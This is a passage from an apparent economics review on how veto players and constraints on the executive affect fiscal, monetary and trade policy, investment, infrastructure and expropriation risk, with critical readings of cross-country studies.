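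The theory of credible commitment gives a reason to doubt this. If vetoes also stop governments from seizing factories or cutting promised tariffs, they encourage investment directly. Suppose a rise in constraints lowers policy volatility by 1 point and raises growth by 0.2 points. The method attributes the whole gain to steadier budgets. If half of it came from safer property, the true effect of a one-point fall in volatility is 0.1 points, half the method's estimate. Corruption is an even less convincing instrument, since it can harm businesses in many ways unrelated to the budget. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues add that causation may run the other way in countries rich in natural resources, because the resources can cause corruption.

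Even if their figures are right, the gain from vetoes through this route is modest. By their estimate, each point of volatility lowers growth by 0.11 points. Combined with the first row of the table, this implies that a rise of 0.1 in POLCON adds about 0.12 points to yearly growth. With the second row, the same rise adds only 0.04 points.

### Steadier growth at a similar pace

Besley and Mueller compared countries' growth in years when XCONST was 7, its highest rating, with growth in all other cases between 1970 and 2010.

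| | Strong constraints | Weaker constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth of income per person | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Share of years in which income per person fell | 22% | 32% |
| Variance of growth, relative to strong constraints | 1 | About 3.5 |

A variance 3.5 times as high means growth typically deviates from its average by 1.9 times as much. The difference in variance is statistically significant, unlike the difference in average growth. Both disasters and booms were more common under weak constraints. Their model of moderation predicts this pattern when a legislature blocks good and bad policies in proportions that roughly cancel out.

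Wealth could also explain these figures, since poorer countries have more volatile growth. Besley and Mueller therefore looked separately at countries that had spent at least five years under strong constraints and at least five under weak ones, and found the same pattern. This comparison is more convincing than one between Norway and Nigeria, because a country's geography and history do not change when its constitution does. But periods of weak constraints often end in a crisis that brings down the regime. If the last years of a dictatorship are unusually turbulent, some of the calm that follows would have come even without stronger constraints.

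Besley and Mueller find similar average growth in constrained and other countries, which seems to conflict with Fatás and Mihov's argument. If constraints make policy steadier and steady policy raises growth, constrained countries should grow noticeably faster. One explanation is that many constrained countries are rich and have little catching up left to do. Another is that vetoes bring the gain Fatás and Mihov describe but also block enough useful changes to cancel most of it. The averages fit either explanation.

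### Monetary policy

Vetoes affect monetary policy indirectly, since a parliament does not vote on interest rates each month. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage (2003), in *The Limits of Delegation*, argued that vetoes influence policy by protecting the central bank. A government can make the bank independent by law, but if it faces no veto players, it can repeal the law or dismiss the bank's governor as soon as it wants lower interest rates. The law then gives the public little reason to expect low inflation.

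In cross-country data, central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation only where governments faced several veto players, and the effect was greater where those players disagreed more. The second result is consistent with Tsebelis's point that the distance between veto players matters as well as their number.

In this arrangement a government needs others' consent to change the bank's powers, but the bank can still adjust interest rates whenever conditions change. This avoids much of the rigidity of having a legislature approve every rate decision. The credibility comes from making it hard to change who sets the rate.

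*Votes and Vetoes* (Henisz and Mansfield, 2006) cites Treisman's finding that inflation is more stable in countries with more veto points, whether it is high or low, and Franzese's similar finding about deficits. A lender may prefer steady inflation of 20% to inflation that jumps between 5% and 35%, because the lender can allow for steady inflation in the interest rate. But this stability would make it harder for a country to bring high inflation down.

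### Trade policy

Workers who fear for their jobs often want protection from imports, and elected governments have reason to listen. Henisz and Mansfield asked whether vetoes weaken this pressure. They used data from 1980 to 2000, and their main estimates cover 44 stable democracies. For each country they related the yearly percentage change in imports as a share of national income to unemployment and POLCON in the year before. In the stable democracies, each extra point of unemployment changed import growth by

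−2.3 + 3.4 × POLCON percentage points

If POLCON is 0.3, import growth is about 10 points lower when unemployment is 10% than when it is 2%. If POLCON is 0.6, the average for the democracies studied, the difference is only 2.1 points. The study found no such pattern in less democratic countries, which fits its argument that autocrats depend less on the general public.

The result holds when Henisz and Mansfield include a separate term for each country, which removes lasting differences in wealth, and when they add current income per person. Their study therefore handles wealth better than the comparisons of fiscal policy do. Its weakness is that it relies on imports, which also fall in a recession because people have less to spend, even if the government leaves tariffs alone. Henisz and Mansfield partly address this with a second measure, which estimates how open each country is after allowing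 for its trading partners' size, wealth and distance. It gives similar results.

The formula also gives implausible results at the top of the scale. Above a POLCON score of about 0.68, it implies that higher unemployment makes imports grow faster, which nothing in their theory predicts. At 0.8, a rise in unemployment from 2% to 10% would add 3.4 points to import growth. This probably results from fitting a straight line to an effect that fades as constraints rise, so their estimates are more reliable near the average than for highly constrained countries such as the United States.

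Henisz and Mansfield also found that countries with few vetoes opened up faster in good times, when more people favour openness. They use differences in the status quo to reconcile two earlier studies that seemed to conflict. In the United States, where trade was already fairly open, divided government impeded further liberalisation. In the former communist countries of the 1990s, trade reform became more likely as the number of veto players grew. There the old policy was highly protectionist, and the new veto players included groups that wanted to end it.

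### American tariffs since 2025

By most measures the United States is among the more constrained countries. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and a tariff bill needs the consent of the House, the Senate and usually the president. Yet in 2025, when unemployment was low, American tariffs changed more abruptly than they had for decades.

Over the previous century Congress had delegated much of its power over tariffs, passing several laws that let the president alter them in particular circumstances, for instance to protect national security. From February 2025 Donald Trump relied on another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows a president to regulate imports in a national emergency but does not mention tariffs. On 2 April he announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country. A week later he suspended most of the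 higher rates for 90 days. The new tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April and fell to 30% in May. He needed no vote in Congress for any of these changes.

Dario Caldara, Matteo Iacoviello and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2020), in *The Economic Effects of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, measure this uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that discuss trade policy and uncertainty together. Their index rose sharply during the tariff disputes of 2018 and 2019 and reached a far higher peak in the spring of 2025. Using data up to the earlier disputes, they found that firms invested less when they became more uncertain about trade policy, and that investment across the American economy also fell when uncertainty rose. Rodrik's model predicts this response, because a factory built to serve a protected market loses value if the tariff disappears. The estimates cannot be applied directly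 to 2025, when the swings were much larger and firms could not assume that a tariff rate would last the month.

The courts did act as a veto, but slowly. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled that the emergency law did not authorise the tariffs, and a federal appeals court largely agreed in August. The government kept collecting the tariffs while it appealed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the law gives the president no power to impose tariffs. By then importers had been paying them for about a year. On the day of the ruling, Trump ordered a new 10% tariff under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

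POLCON does not capture well how easily a president can change some policies alone. Its formula assumes that every veto player must agree before policy changes, but a court can object only afterwards and only if somebody sues. The index also gives a country one score for all its policies. In 1990 the United States scored 0.41 on the version without courts and regions, though under the formula any policy that the president can change alone should score 0. The index suits public spending better, because most governments need their legislature's approval for a budget.

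Delegation can even make vetoes protect a new policy instead of the old one. When a tariff requires a new law, the House and the Senate can each protect the old rate by refusing to act. If the president can impose a tariff alone, the new rate becomes the status quo. Congress can pass a bill to cancel it, but the president can veto that bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. An importer who relied on the old rate then needs the support of 67 senators, when 51 or fewer could once have blocked the change.

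## Investment data from countries, sectors and utilities

The theory of credible commitment predicts that political constraints lead people to invest more, so steady budgets and tariffs are only indirect evidence for it. Economists have tested that prediction on countries, on individual industries, and on telephone and electricity networks, where most of an investor's costs are sunk.

### Growth and private investment

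Growth should be faster where investors feel safe. Henisz found that a one-standard-deviation rise in POLCON, roughly the difference between El Salvador and Taiwan, is associated with 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more growth a year. Over thirty years, that extra growth would make a country 16% to 31% richer than it would otherwise have been.

The range comes from three statistical methods. The simplest gives 0.9 points. The second, which allows for growth influencing some of its supposed causes, gives 0.5. The third, which also tries to remove lasting, unmeasured differences between countries, gives 0.8. Henisz considers the third the most defensible but warns that its results are extremely sensitive to which factors the researcher includes.

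His regressions control for each country's initial income, life expectancy, government consumption and other influences on growth. He argues that they understate the effect of constraints, because countries with strong political institutions probably have better-educated workers and more capital. This is true if the constraints helped to produce those advantages, but the estimates may be too high if wealth and education came first and made it easier to constrain rulers.

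Henisz also counted how often each country changed its leader. Two of the three methods show no significant relation between these changes and growth, and the third shows only a small negative one. Investors may therefore care less about how often leaders change than about what a new leader can do.

In *Private Investment and Political Institutions*, circulated in 2000 and published in 2002, Stasavage found that private investment tends to be higher where there are more veto players, and that the effect is stronger among countries that invest little than among those that invest a lot.

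Stasavage concludes that checks on government are sufficient for credibility but not necessary. Some governments with a single veto player attract plenty of investment, so they must have reassured investors in another way, perhaps through reputation. Suppose, for example, that private investment in countries with one veto player ranges from 5% to 20% of national income, and that adding two veto players would raise the lowest figure to 7% but leave the highest unchanged.

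"Sufficient" is a strong word, since the country at 7% in this example would still be far behind the one at 20%. Stasavage's work on England also casts some doubt on the claim, because Parliament's veto reassured lenders mainly when the lenders' allies were in power. A safer claim is that checks make very low investment less likely.

### Dutch firms and newly constrained governments

Besley and Mueller compared investment in the same countries before and after their constraints changed, as they did for growth. The Dutch central bank gave them records of what Dutch multinationals invested abroad between 1983 and 2012. They grouped these investments into 21 sectors and matched them with Polity ratings for 156 countries. They counted constraints as strong only when XCONST was 7, the top rating. During the period, 33 countries moved into or out of that category, including Argentina, Poland, South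 Africa, Thailand and Turkey.

Their main equation is

expected inflow = exp(country-sector constant + sector-year constant + γ × strong constraints)

where "strong constraints" is 1 if XCONST is 7 and 0 otherwise. The first constant captures everything lasting about, say, Polish manufacturing, such as its distance from Rotterdam. The second captures whatever happens to Dutch investment in manufacturing worldwide in a given year. The coefficient γ then measures whether a sector receives more than its usual share of Dutch money once its country's constraints become strong.

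Besley and Mueller repeated the test using total Dutch investment in each country, investment from all members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and United Nations data on investment from all countries.

| Source of the investment | γ | Rise as reported | Rise implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, by sector | 0.902 | 90% | 146% |
| Netherlands, by country | 0.821 | 82% | 127% |
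| All OECD members | 0.521 | 52% | 68% |
| All countries | 0.392 | 39% | 48% |

The two columns of percentages differ because Besley and Mueller read γ as a percentage, which is accurate only when γ is small. In the first row γ is 0.902, and since e^0.902 is about 2.46, their equation implies that inflows are 146% higher. The estimates are also imprecise. The margin of error for the first row runs from a 38% rise to one of about 340%.

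The number of industries receiving any Dutch investment also went up by about 40%, so the rise doesn't come only from a few huge deals. The rise remains after accounting for income per person, population, European Union membership and political unrest.

Part of the apparent benefit of strong constraints probably comes from economic reform. Many governments freed trade and the movement of capital at about the time their constraints became strong. In Besley and Mueller's simplest regression, the coefficient for total Dutch investment is 0.787, which implies a rise of 120%. When they include measures of those reforms, it falls to 0.438, or 55%. The two figures are not fully comparable because the sample with reform data is smaller.

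They also tried to deal with reverse causation by predicting each country's constraints from those of its neighbours, which produces much larger effects. The country-level coefficient of 2.191 implies that strong constraints multiply inflows almost ninefold, which is hard to believe. The method assumes that changes in neighbouring countries affect investment only by spreading strong constraints. Eastern Europe after 1989 is an obvious problem, because the whole region opened to foreign firms at once.

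### When investors responded

Besley and Mueller estimated investment inflows for each of the four years before and after constraints became strong, because a steady rise in the years beforehand would probably have had another cause. In the sector data, inflows in the year of the change were about 18% below their usual level under weak constraints. They were 109% above that level a year later and stayed about 60% above it for the following three years.

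A one-year lag is plausible, since firms need time to notice a political change and arrange an investment. Besley and Mueller report no discernible trend before the change, but their figures show a slump. Inflows were 47% below their usual level three years before the change (a statistically significant fall), 28% below it two years before and 17% below it one year before. Some of the later jump may therefore be a recovery from the old regime's last troubled years. Recovery can't explain all of it, because inflows rose well above their earlier normal level and stayed there.

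### The step from 6 to 7

Besley and Mueller's result depends entirely on the top rating. When they estimate each XCONST rating separately, the sector data give the following pattern.

| XCONST | Inflows compared with the lowest rating | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 times | Yes |
| 3 | 0.8 times | No |
| 4 | 1.6 times | No |
| 5 | 1.5 times | No |
| 6 | 1.3 times | No |
| 7 | 3.2 times | Yes |

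They argue that the constraints are fully binding only at a rating of 7, the only one at which another body has at least as much authority as the executive. A legislature that can delay a decree, as at 3, may indeed do little to reassure someone planning a factory. But the theory doesn't explain why countries rated 2 attract almost as much investment as those rated 7. A few large deals may be responsible, because countries rated 7 receive investment in significantly more industries than those with the lowest rating, while countries rated 2 don't.

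It is also unclear what investors are responding to when a rating rises from 6 to 7. Polity's coders gave Argentina a 7 in 2015 because Mauricio Macri had won the presidency while his opponents controlled Congress. The Dutch data end before then, but the example shows how a country can acquire "strong constraints" through an election, without changing its constitution. Investors may welcome such a president's policies as much as the limits on his power.

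Measures that do not rely on the top rating also give some support. When Besley and Mueller instead count checks on the executive, each additional check is associated with 11% or 12% more Dutch investment. Countries receive about 70% more when their highest judges have life tenure than when they do not.

### Steadier growth or less favouritism?

Besley and Mueller attribute the extra investment to steadier growth. They argue that investors judge a newly constrained country largely by the record of other constrained countries. The version of their account that best fits the country data gives this record as much weight as 46 years of the country's own experience. They estimate that Poland would have received about €3 billion less than the nearly €4 billion a year it did receive if investors had not come to expect steadier growth.

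In the same calculation, lower expected volatility raised investment in all 33 countries. But this result follows largely from the method, which assigns the constrained group's low volatility to any country that enters the group, almost regardless of how the country's own economy behaves.

The investors in the data also care more about volatility than the theory predicts. In Besley and Mueller's model of moderation, a fall in variance should matter only a quarter as much as an equal rise in average productivity growth, but in their estimates it matters slightly more. Something besides moderation probably attracted these investors, perhaps a lower risk of broken promises.

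Another benefit of strong political constraints is fairer treatment of foreign firms. Besley and Mueller used a database of listed companies with a politician, or someone close to one, among their large shareholders or top managers. Strong constraints raised Dutch investment by about 76% in host-country sectors with at least one such company, and made no measurable difference in other sectors. This comparison covers only about 35 countries, but it suggests that constraints help foreign firms partly by making it harder for a government to favour their local rivals, which is a benefit even when the government has made no promise to investors.

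### Elections and broken promises

A change in political constraints usually comes with many other political changes. Elections on fixed dates offer a cleaner test because their timing doesn't depend on the state of the economy. If investors fear what the next president might do, they should hold back as the vote approaches, but less so where other institutions limit the president's power.

Canes-Wrone, Ponce de Leon and Thieme (2023), in *Institutional constraints on the executive, investment, and elections*, found in four decades of data from 57 developing democracies that the prospect of a change of leader affected investment less where the executive was more constrained. This difference was greater in presidential and semi-presidential systems with fixed elections than in parliamentary ones. A parliament can remove a prime minister at any time, but investors who dislike a president may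 have to wait out a full term.

This is some of the best evidence that constraints reassure investors, because it pinpoints when reassurance should matter. It is weaker evidence of how much investment a country gains in the long run. A firm that postpones a factory until after the election may still build it, so constraints could smooth the timing of investment without adding much to the total.

Elections may also give leaders a reason to keep promises. In *Democratic Governance and Multinational Corporations*, Jensen (2003) compared 114 countries and found that democracies attracted up to 70% more foreign direct investment as a share of national income. According to Jensen, most earlier scholars had expected foreign firms to prefer dictators, who can offer generous terms and suppress unions. He believed that democracy attracts firms mainly by making governments more credible, so he also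 tested whether it affected governments' credit ratings in 79 countries.

Jensen offers two explanations for that credibility. Veto players make it harder to reverse a policy, and voters may punish leaders who break promises ("audience costs"). He considers the second better supported. But audience costs protect an investor only if voters disapprove of the particular broken promise. A government that cuts the electricity tariff an unpopular foreign company charges may gain votes.

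Besley and Mueller's data point towards constraints rather than the way leaders are selected. Once they accounted for strong constraints, they found no significant relation between Dutch investment and how openly or competitively a country chose its leader. But competitive elections and strong constraints often arrive together, so even comparing each country with its own past has limited power to separate their effects.

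### Telephones and power stations

In 1994 Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller examined how political institutions affect a government's ability to commit itself, using telecommunications as their main case. Mario Bergara, Henisz and Spiller studied electricity in 1998. Both works belong to a literature on why infrastructure is especially sensitive to politics. Much of its early evidence came from case studies.

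Henisz (2002), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, tested the idea on more than 100 countries over a much longer period. He used a version of POLCON that leaves out courts and regions, and began by examining how soon each country acquired its first telephones and power stations after they became available in the 1870s and 1880s.

His model gives predictions for an African country that is not a colony, some years after the technology first appeared anywhere.

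| Technology and years since it first appeared | Average constraints | Constraints one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones, 10 years | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Telephones, 25 years | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Electricity, 10 years | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Electricity, 25 years | 25.8% | 43.7% |

Adding political constraints also improves the model's predictions of when each country first had telephones or electricity. The average error falls from 16.3 years to 13.1 for telephones and from 9.2 to 7.6 for electricity. Japan, for example, had telephones by 1892. The model predicts 1939 without constraints and 1892 with them. For Germany, which had telephones by 1888, adding constraints makes the prediction worse, moving it from 1902 to 1910.

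These results are weaker than they look. Henisz had economic data for fewer than 300 of the thousands of country-years before adoption, so this test can't separate the effect of political constraints from that of wealth. He also kept countries in the data after they had acquired the technology and counted every later year as another case of adoption. A country that had telephones in 1900 but a strong parliament only from 1950 therefore adds decades of apparent support for the theory, even though the telephones came before the parliament was strong.

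His second test deals with some of these problems by measuring how fast each network grew after it started. It covers up to 129 countries and controls for income, lasting differences between countries and changes that affected every country in a given year. A rise of one standard deviation in constraints is associated with faster growth, by 0.2 percentage points a year for telephones per person and 0.4 points for generating capacity. After fifty years, this amounts to roughly 10% more telephones and 20% more capacity.

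These effects are modest for investments so exposed to politics. Henisz regards them as a minimum, because constraints may also make a country richer and so increase its demand for telephones and electricity. State ownership could also explain why the effects are modest. *Policy Risk, Political Capabilities and International Investment Strategy* (Holburn and Zelner, 2008) reports that only a handful of countries allowed any private investment in power stations before 1990. A government that builds its own plant has no outside owner to reassure. Henisz argues, however, that managers of state companies also want income they can control, so they too invest less when politicians can interfere at will. This may be true, but the effect is probably weaker than for a private owner who could lose everything.

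In related work on electricity, Zelner and Henisz found that political constraints increased investment only where industrial users had substantial political influence. Factories that use a lot of power gain from lower tariffs and may press the government to cut them. Without that pressure, the government has less reason to break its promise, so the power to veto a cut makes little difference. Similarly, in the power plant example, the upper chamber made no difference when the government was unlikely to attempt a cut.

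### Firms that are used to political risk

In the 1990s more than 60 countries opened power generation to foreign firms. Holburn and Zelner studied 747 investments abroad by 186 firms from 28 countries, excluding investments in the United States and Canada. The investments had a combined capacity of about 130 gigawatts. Almost a quarter of private firms' investments went to the quarter of countries with the weakest political constraints, as measured by POLCON. This is nearly a proportional share, but the count does not adjust for the size of each market or how badly it needed electricity.

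Holburn and Zelner argue that some firms have learned at home how to deal with unpredictable governments. A company from a country with an unchecked executive knows how to find out who really makes a decision and how to influence that person. Its managers expect policy to change and plan accordingly. In their data, weak political constraints abroad deterred such firms less than other firms, and some even preferred risky countries, where their political skills gave them an advantage over competitors.

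Weak constraints at home can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the investments in the riskiest quarter of countries came from firms based in the fifth of countries with the strongest political constraints. Holburn and Zelner also looked at how much groups within the home country compete for political favours, using income inequality and ethnic divisions as rough measures. Firms from more unequal or more divided countries were also less sensitive to risk. These are indirect measures of what managers know, and a firm might invest in a risky country because it has few other opportunities.

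If Holburn and Zelner are right, a country with weak constraints may still get power stations, which is consistent with Stasavage's view that checks are not necessary for investment. But the firms that build them may be those best at handling politicians rather than those that can produce electricity most cheaply. Those firms would also have little reason to support stronger constraints, which would let less politically skilled competitors into the market.

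The benefit of a veto therefore depends partly on where the investors come from. The Dutch government is highly constrained, so Dutch firms should be more nervous than most about unchecked governments. Besley and Mueller's estimates fit this prediction, with the effect largest for Dutch investment, smaller for investment from all OECD members, and smallest for investment from the whole world. Differences in how the three datasets record investment could produce the same order, but a government that wants to know how much investment stronger constraints would attract should look first at the worldwide estimate, which is less than half the Dutch one.

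## Evidence on expropriation and the security of property rights

Investors may favour countries with constrained governments for many reasons, including steadier growth and fairer treatment relative to local rivals. The investment figures therefore don't show directly whether constraints stop governments from taking property. Researchers have tried to answer that question by studying expropriation, a government's taking of private property, usually without full payment.

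### What counts as secure property

A government can seize an asset outright, as Venezuela did in 2010 when it decreed the immediate nationalisation of a foreign-owned maker of glass containers (Esberg and Perlman 2023, *Covert Confiscation*). It can also leave the owner in place and take the asset's value gradually, through taxes, regulations or limits on sending profits abroad. Many researchers rely on experts' ratings of expropriation risk rather than observed cases of either kind.

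| What researchers measure | Example | Could a veto on new law stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outright seizure | The state nationalises a power plant | Yes, if the seizure needs a new law; no, if an existing law lets a minister order it |
| Gradual taking | A special tax on the plant's profits, or a refusal to exchange them for dollars | Often for a tax, rarely for a decision by a regulator or central bank |
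| Experts' ratings | A score of 4 out of 10 for protection against expropriation | Only indirectly, if the veto changes what experts expect the government to do |

Seizure deters investors more than gradual taking does. In the power plant example, the investor could accept up to a 43% chance of a tariff cut. If the government instead seized the plant and paid nothing, the expected return would be 130 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of seizure. This covers the cost of 100 only when *p* is below about 23%.

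*Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (2017) reports that a one-standard-deviation fall in expropriation risk is associated with 72% more foreign direct investment, and that the risk of losing the capital altogether matters more than risks that only reduce its return. Part of this correlation may reflect other things that attract investors to safe countries.

*Political Risk Spreads* presents evidence that, on average, risk ratings predict later losses, including claims on political-risk insurance. But one widely used rating covers everything from a changed contract to outright seizure, so we can't tell from a better score which of these a country's vetoes have prevented.

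### Protection against the state and against other citizens

A merchant can lose money because a customer refuses to pay or because the government takes her warehouse. Acemoglu and Johnson asked in *Unbundling Institutions* (2005) which danger does more economic harm. They use "property rights institutions" for whatever protects citizens from the government and powerful elites, and "contracting institutions" for whatever helps citizens enforce agreements with each other.

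They expected protection from the state to matter more than the enforcement of private contracts. A lender who faces slow courts can charge higher interest, ask for collateral or deal only with people she knows. But she can't write a contract that protects her from the state, because the state enforces contracts.

In "Unbundling Institutions", Acemoglu and Johnson measured contracting institutions with an index of legal formalism, which rises with the number of formal steps needed to collect on a bounced cheque. For property rights institutions, they preferred XCONST, the Polity measure of constraints on the executive, to ratings of expropriation risk because it describes political procedures and not just outcomes. They acknowledged that XCONST doesn't capture expropriation by the legislature or by powerful people outside government.

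Rich countries may be able to afford better institutions, so Acemoglu and Johnson looked for instruments in colonial history. Many Europeans settled where disease killed few of them, and they set up institutions that protected their own property. Where as many as half died each year, colonisers mostly ruled to extract wealth, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue that weak limits on rulers outlasted independence. They used the death rate of potential settlers as an instrument for XCONST. For legal formalism, they used whether a country had English common law, because Britain imposed it on its colonies and it tends to involve simpler procedures than French-style civil law.

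Each instrument predicts only one of the two kinds of institution. Settler mortality predicts XCONST, and English law predicts legal formalism. The separation is less clear when expropriation ratings replace XCONST, because countries with English law also have better ratings.

Their basic equation for income is

log income per person = constant + α × legal formalism + β × XCONST

The table gives their results for 51 former colonies, with the effects on income converted from logarithms.

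| Change | Outcome | Simple regression | With colonial instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCONST rises by one point | Income per person | 36% higher | 2.7 times as high |
| XCONST rises by one point | Investment as a share of national income | +1.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Legal formalism rises by one point | Income per person | 15% lower | 5% higher |
| Legal formalism rises by one point | Investment as a share of national income | −1.05 points | −0.8 points |

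In the last column, both effects of XCONST are statistically significant, but those of legal formalism are not. Legal formalism did matter for the size of stock markets, which suggests that weak contract enforcement changes how firms raise money more than how much they invest.

The effect on income is almost too large to believe. If each point multiplies income by 2.7, a country that moved from 3 to 7 would become about 50 times as rich. The margin of error for a single point is also wide, from about 1.5 times to about 4.7. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the gap between the columns to XCONST being a poor measure of real constraints, which makes the effect of constraints look too small in a simple regression. Another possibility is that settler mortality captures other advantages of the places where Europeans settled.

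### The dispute over settler mortality

Education is one possible alternative explanation. Edward Glaeser and his co-authors, who also criticised XCONST, objected that settlers brought their schooling and skills with them as well as their institutions. In 2014 Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and Robinson replied with a study that used historical differences in missionary activity to separate the effects of education and institutions. They found that the effect of institutions remained, while the apparent effect of education became much smaller.

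Disease may also keep countries poor directly. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans but had much less effect on local adults, who had inherited or acquired immunity. This only partly answers the objection, because some children die of these diseases before they acquire immunity.

In 2012 the economist David Albouy pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries in the original dataset had death rates taken from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers on campaign with labourers and bishops. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and expropriation risk was no longer robust. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had discarded almost 60% of their sample despite good evidence about European deaths in those places. They also found that capping the most extreme death rates strengthened their results.

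Acemoglu and Johnson's second instrument, population density in 1500, helps answer Albouy's objection because it doesn't depend on the disputed death rates. They argue that Europeans were more likely to set up forced labour where many people already lived. With this instrument, the coefficient on XCONST was 0.88, close to the 0.99 they obtained with settler mortality. This result doesn't rule out other lasting effects of European settlement, because density also influenced where Europeans settled.

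Even if the instruments are sound, political constraints may not raise income mainly by protecting property. Braunfels (2016), in *Further Unbundling Institutions*, separated the effects of political institutions from those of the rules that protect property, again for former colonies. He found that political institutions had a strong effect on income. He also found some evidence that property protection affected income, but none that contract enforcement did.

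### Seizures and insurance prices

Records of actual seizures avoid some of these difficulties. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment* (Li 2009) studied expropriations in 63 developing countries between 1960 and 1990. Democracies were most likely to expropriate when their leaders faced few constraints and changed often. Autocrats were least likely to expropriate when they faced strong constraints and had long been in power.

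Li's results support the theory of credible commitment in both kinds of regime, but they also suggest that constraints are only part of the explanation. A leader who expects to leave office soon can spend the proceeds of a seizure and let a successor deal with the lost investment, while an autocrat who expects to rule for another twenty years has more reason to keep investors.

A legislature doesn't always constrain a ruler. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, found that dictatorships with legislatures were less likely to nationalise oil, except where one man dominated the regime. In those personalist regimes, having a legislature was associated with a higher risk. This would make sense if such a ruler fills the legislature with followers who approve whatever he does.

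*State Capitalism and FDI Expropriation in Latin America* (2015), which covers 18 countries from 1980 to 2008, argues that leaders who feel both constrained and insecure are more likely to act alone by expropriating foreign firms. For example, a president who can't get a spending programme through Congress may still be able to take over an oil company by decree.

The price of political-risk insurance also measures the risk of expropriation. Insurers lose money if they misjudge that risk, so they have a stronger reason than most experts to be accurate. According to Esberg and Perlman, Nathan Jensen found in 2008 that insurers charged less to cover investments in democracies against expropriation, and he attributed the difference to constraints on the executive. However, his evidence concerns expected rather than actual losses, and insurers may assume that democracies are safer.

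Findings conflict on whether veto players reduce foreign exchange risk. In a 2011 study of 127 countries, Stephen Weymouth measured the security of property by governments' commitments on foreign exchange, and found that property was more secure where there were more veto players. But Graham, Johnston and Kingsley (2018, also described by Esberg and Perlman) found that veto players reduced the rated risk of expropriation but not "transfer risk", the risk that a government stops investors from moving money out of the country. A power plant owner who earns pesos and can't exchange them has lost much of the plant's value, though she still owns it. The two studies measure risk differently, so they don't settle whether veto players protect her from that loss.

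### Overt and covert takings

Esberg and Perlman offer an explanation for these mixed results. They suspected that constrained governments choose less visible ways of taking property, and they sorted recorded expropriations in developing countries into four types.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal expropriation | The government takes the asset openly, by law or executive order | Venezuela's decree of 2010 |
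| Intervention | Officials or private groups seize the asset outside the law, and the government lets them | In 2003, 25 policemen in Côte d'Ivoire took over the offices of an American telephone operator |
| Forced sale | The government threatens the owner until he sells at a low price | Bolivia's purchase of energy companies, which it described as voluntary |
| Forced renegotiation | The government uses threats to rewrite a contract | Jamaica's 470% increase in levies on foreign bauxite mines in 1974, with further changes "subject to negotiation" |

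Esberg and Perlman call formal expropriation "overt" and the other three types "covert". An earlier draft of their study, from 2021, covers 628 expropriations in 89 countries between 1960 and 2006. About 55% of those they could classify were overt. They compared the expropriations with a rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the legislature and bodies such as auditors can investigate the executive.

Among governments that expropriated, those under stronger oversight were more likely to use covert methods. Moving from the first to the third quartile of the oversight rating made an expropriation 24.3% less likely to be overt. When Esberg and Perlman also included years without expropriation, moving from no oversight to full oversight was associated with 0.126 fewer overt expropriations a year, or about one fewer every eight years. It was also associated with 0.025 fewer covert expropriations a year,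 but this difference was not statistically significant.

The published version, which extends the data to 2014, concludes that constrained governments are nearly as likely as others to expropriate covertly. The draft's figures are less conclusive. Within the margin of error, the effect of constraints on covert takings ranges from a fall of about 0.1 a year to a rise of about 0.05, so constraints may prevent a fair number of them. Covert takings are also harder to detect, and researchers may miss more of them in countries whose governments have the most reason to hide them.

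When Esberg and Perlman replaced the oversight rating with POLCON, the results were broadly similar but much less precise. The evidence is therefore clearer for a legislature's ability to investigate the executive than for the number of vetoes over new laws.

Insurance data may eventually help too. *Political Risk Insurance*, by Arel-Bundock, Peinhardt and Pond, collected more than 5,000 contracts that an American government agency had issued since 1961, with every claim investors made under them. The claims record several kinds of losses, including some that never make the news, but they cover only investors who bought this insurance.

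### How governments get around a legislative veto

A veto on new laws protects existing law. If existing law lets a minister take over a company by decree, the veto also protects that power, because repealing it would require the veto holder's consent. American importers had this problem with the 2025 tariffs. A government can also take property by doing nothing, for instance by ignoring squatters on a farm or refusing to enforce a court's judgment. A veto can't prevent either, because neither requires a bill.

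Governments can also expropriate through regulatory agencies. An electricity regulator can delay a permit, order an expensive repair or reinterpret the tariff formula until the plant's owner agrees to sell. According to the American Economic Association's *The economics of autocratic legalism* (2023), modern autocracies have become better at taking property in ways that appear legal.

When a legislature does have a vote, the owner may already have given in. In 2012 Kyrgyzstan's parliament blocked the nationalisation of a Canadian company's gold mine, but let a commission pursue a new contract that would favour the state. In Bolivia, opposition senators who might have blocked new contracts for foreign gas companies seem to have accepted them after the government improved the companies' terms.

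The Bolivian case suggests that a veto can help investors even when a government gets around it. In the power plant example, the upper chamber halved a 50% risk that the government would cut the owner's return from 130 to 60. Suppose the government achieves four-fifths of the blocked cuts by threatening the owner. The overall risk rises from 25% to 45%, the expected return falls to 98.5, and nobody builds the plant. But if the owner can get better terms in these forced deals and keep 90 instead of 60, the expected return is

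130 − (0.25 × 70) − (0.20 × 40) = 104.5

and the investor builds. Some governments also pay for part of what they take. *The Politics of Compensation for Expropriation*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that they do this to limit the damage to themselves, and partial payment would have the same effect on the calculation as a milder deal.

An owner who faces a decree or a hostile regulator needs someone who can review and reverse the executive's actions. An independent court can do this if officials obey it. Besley and Mueller's finding about judges with life tenure is consistent with this, although countries that grant life tenure may differ in other ways. Courts that are good at collecting debts are not necessarily good at protecting owners from the executive. In Acemoglu and Johnson's survey data, firms complained more about the courts where contracting institutions were weak, and more about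 corruption and unpredictable government where constraints on the executive were weak.

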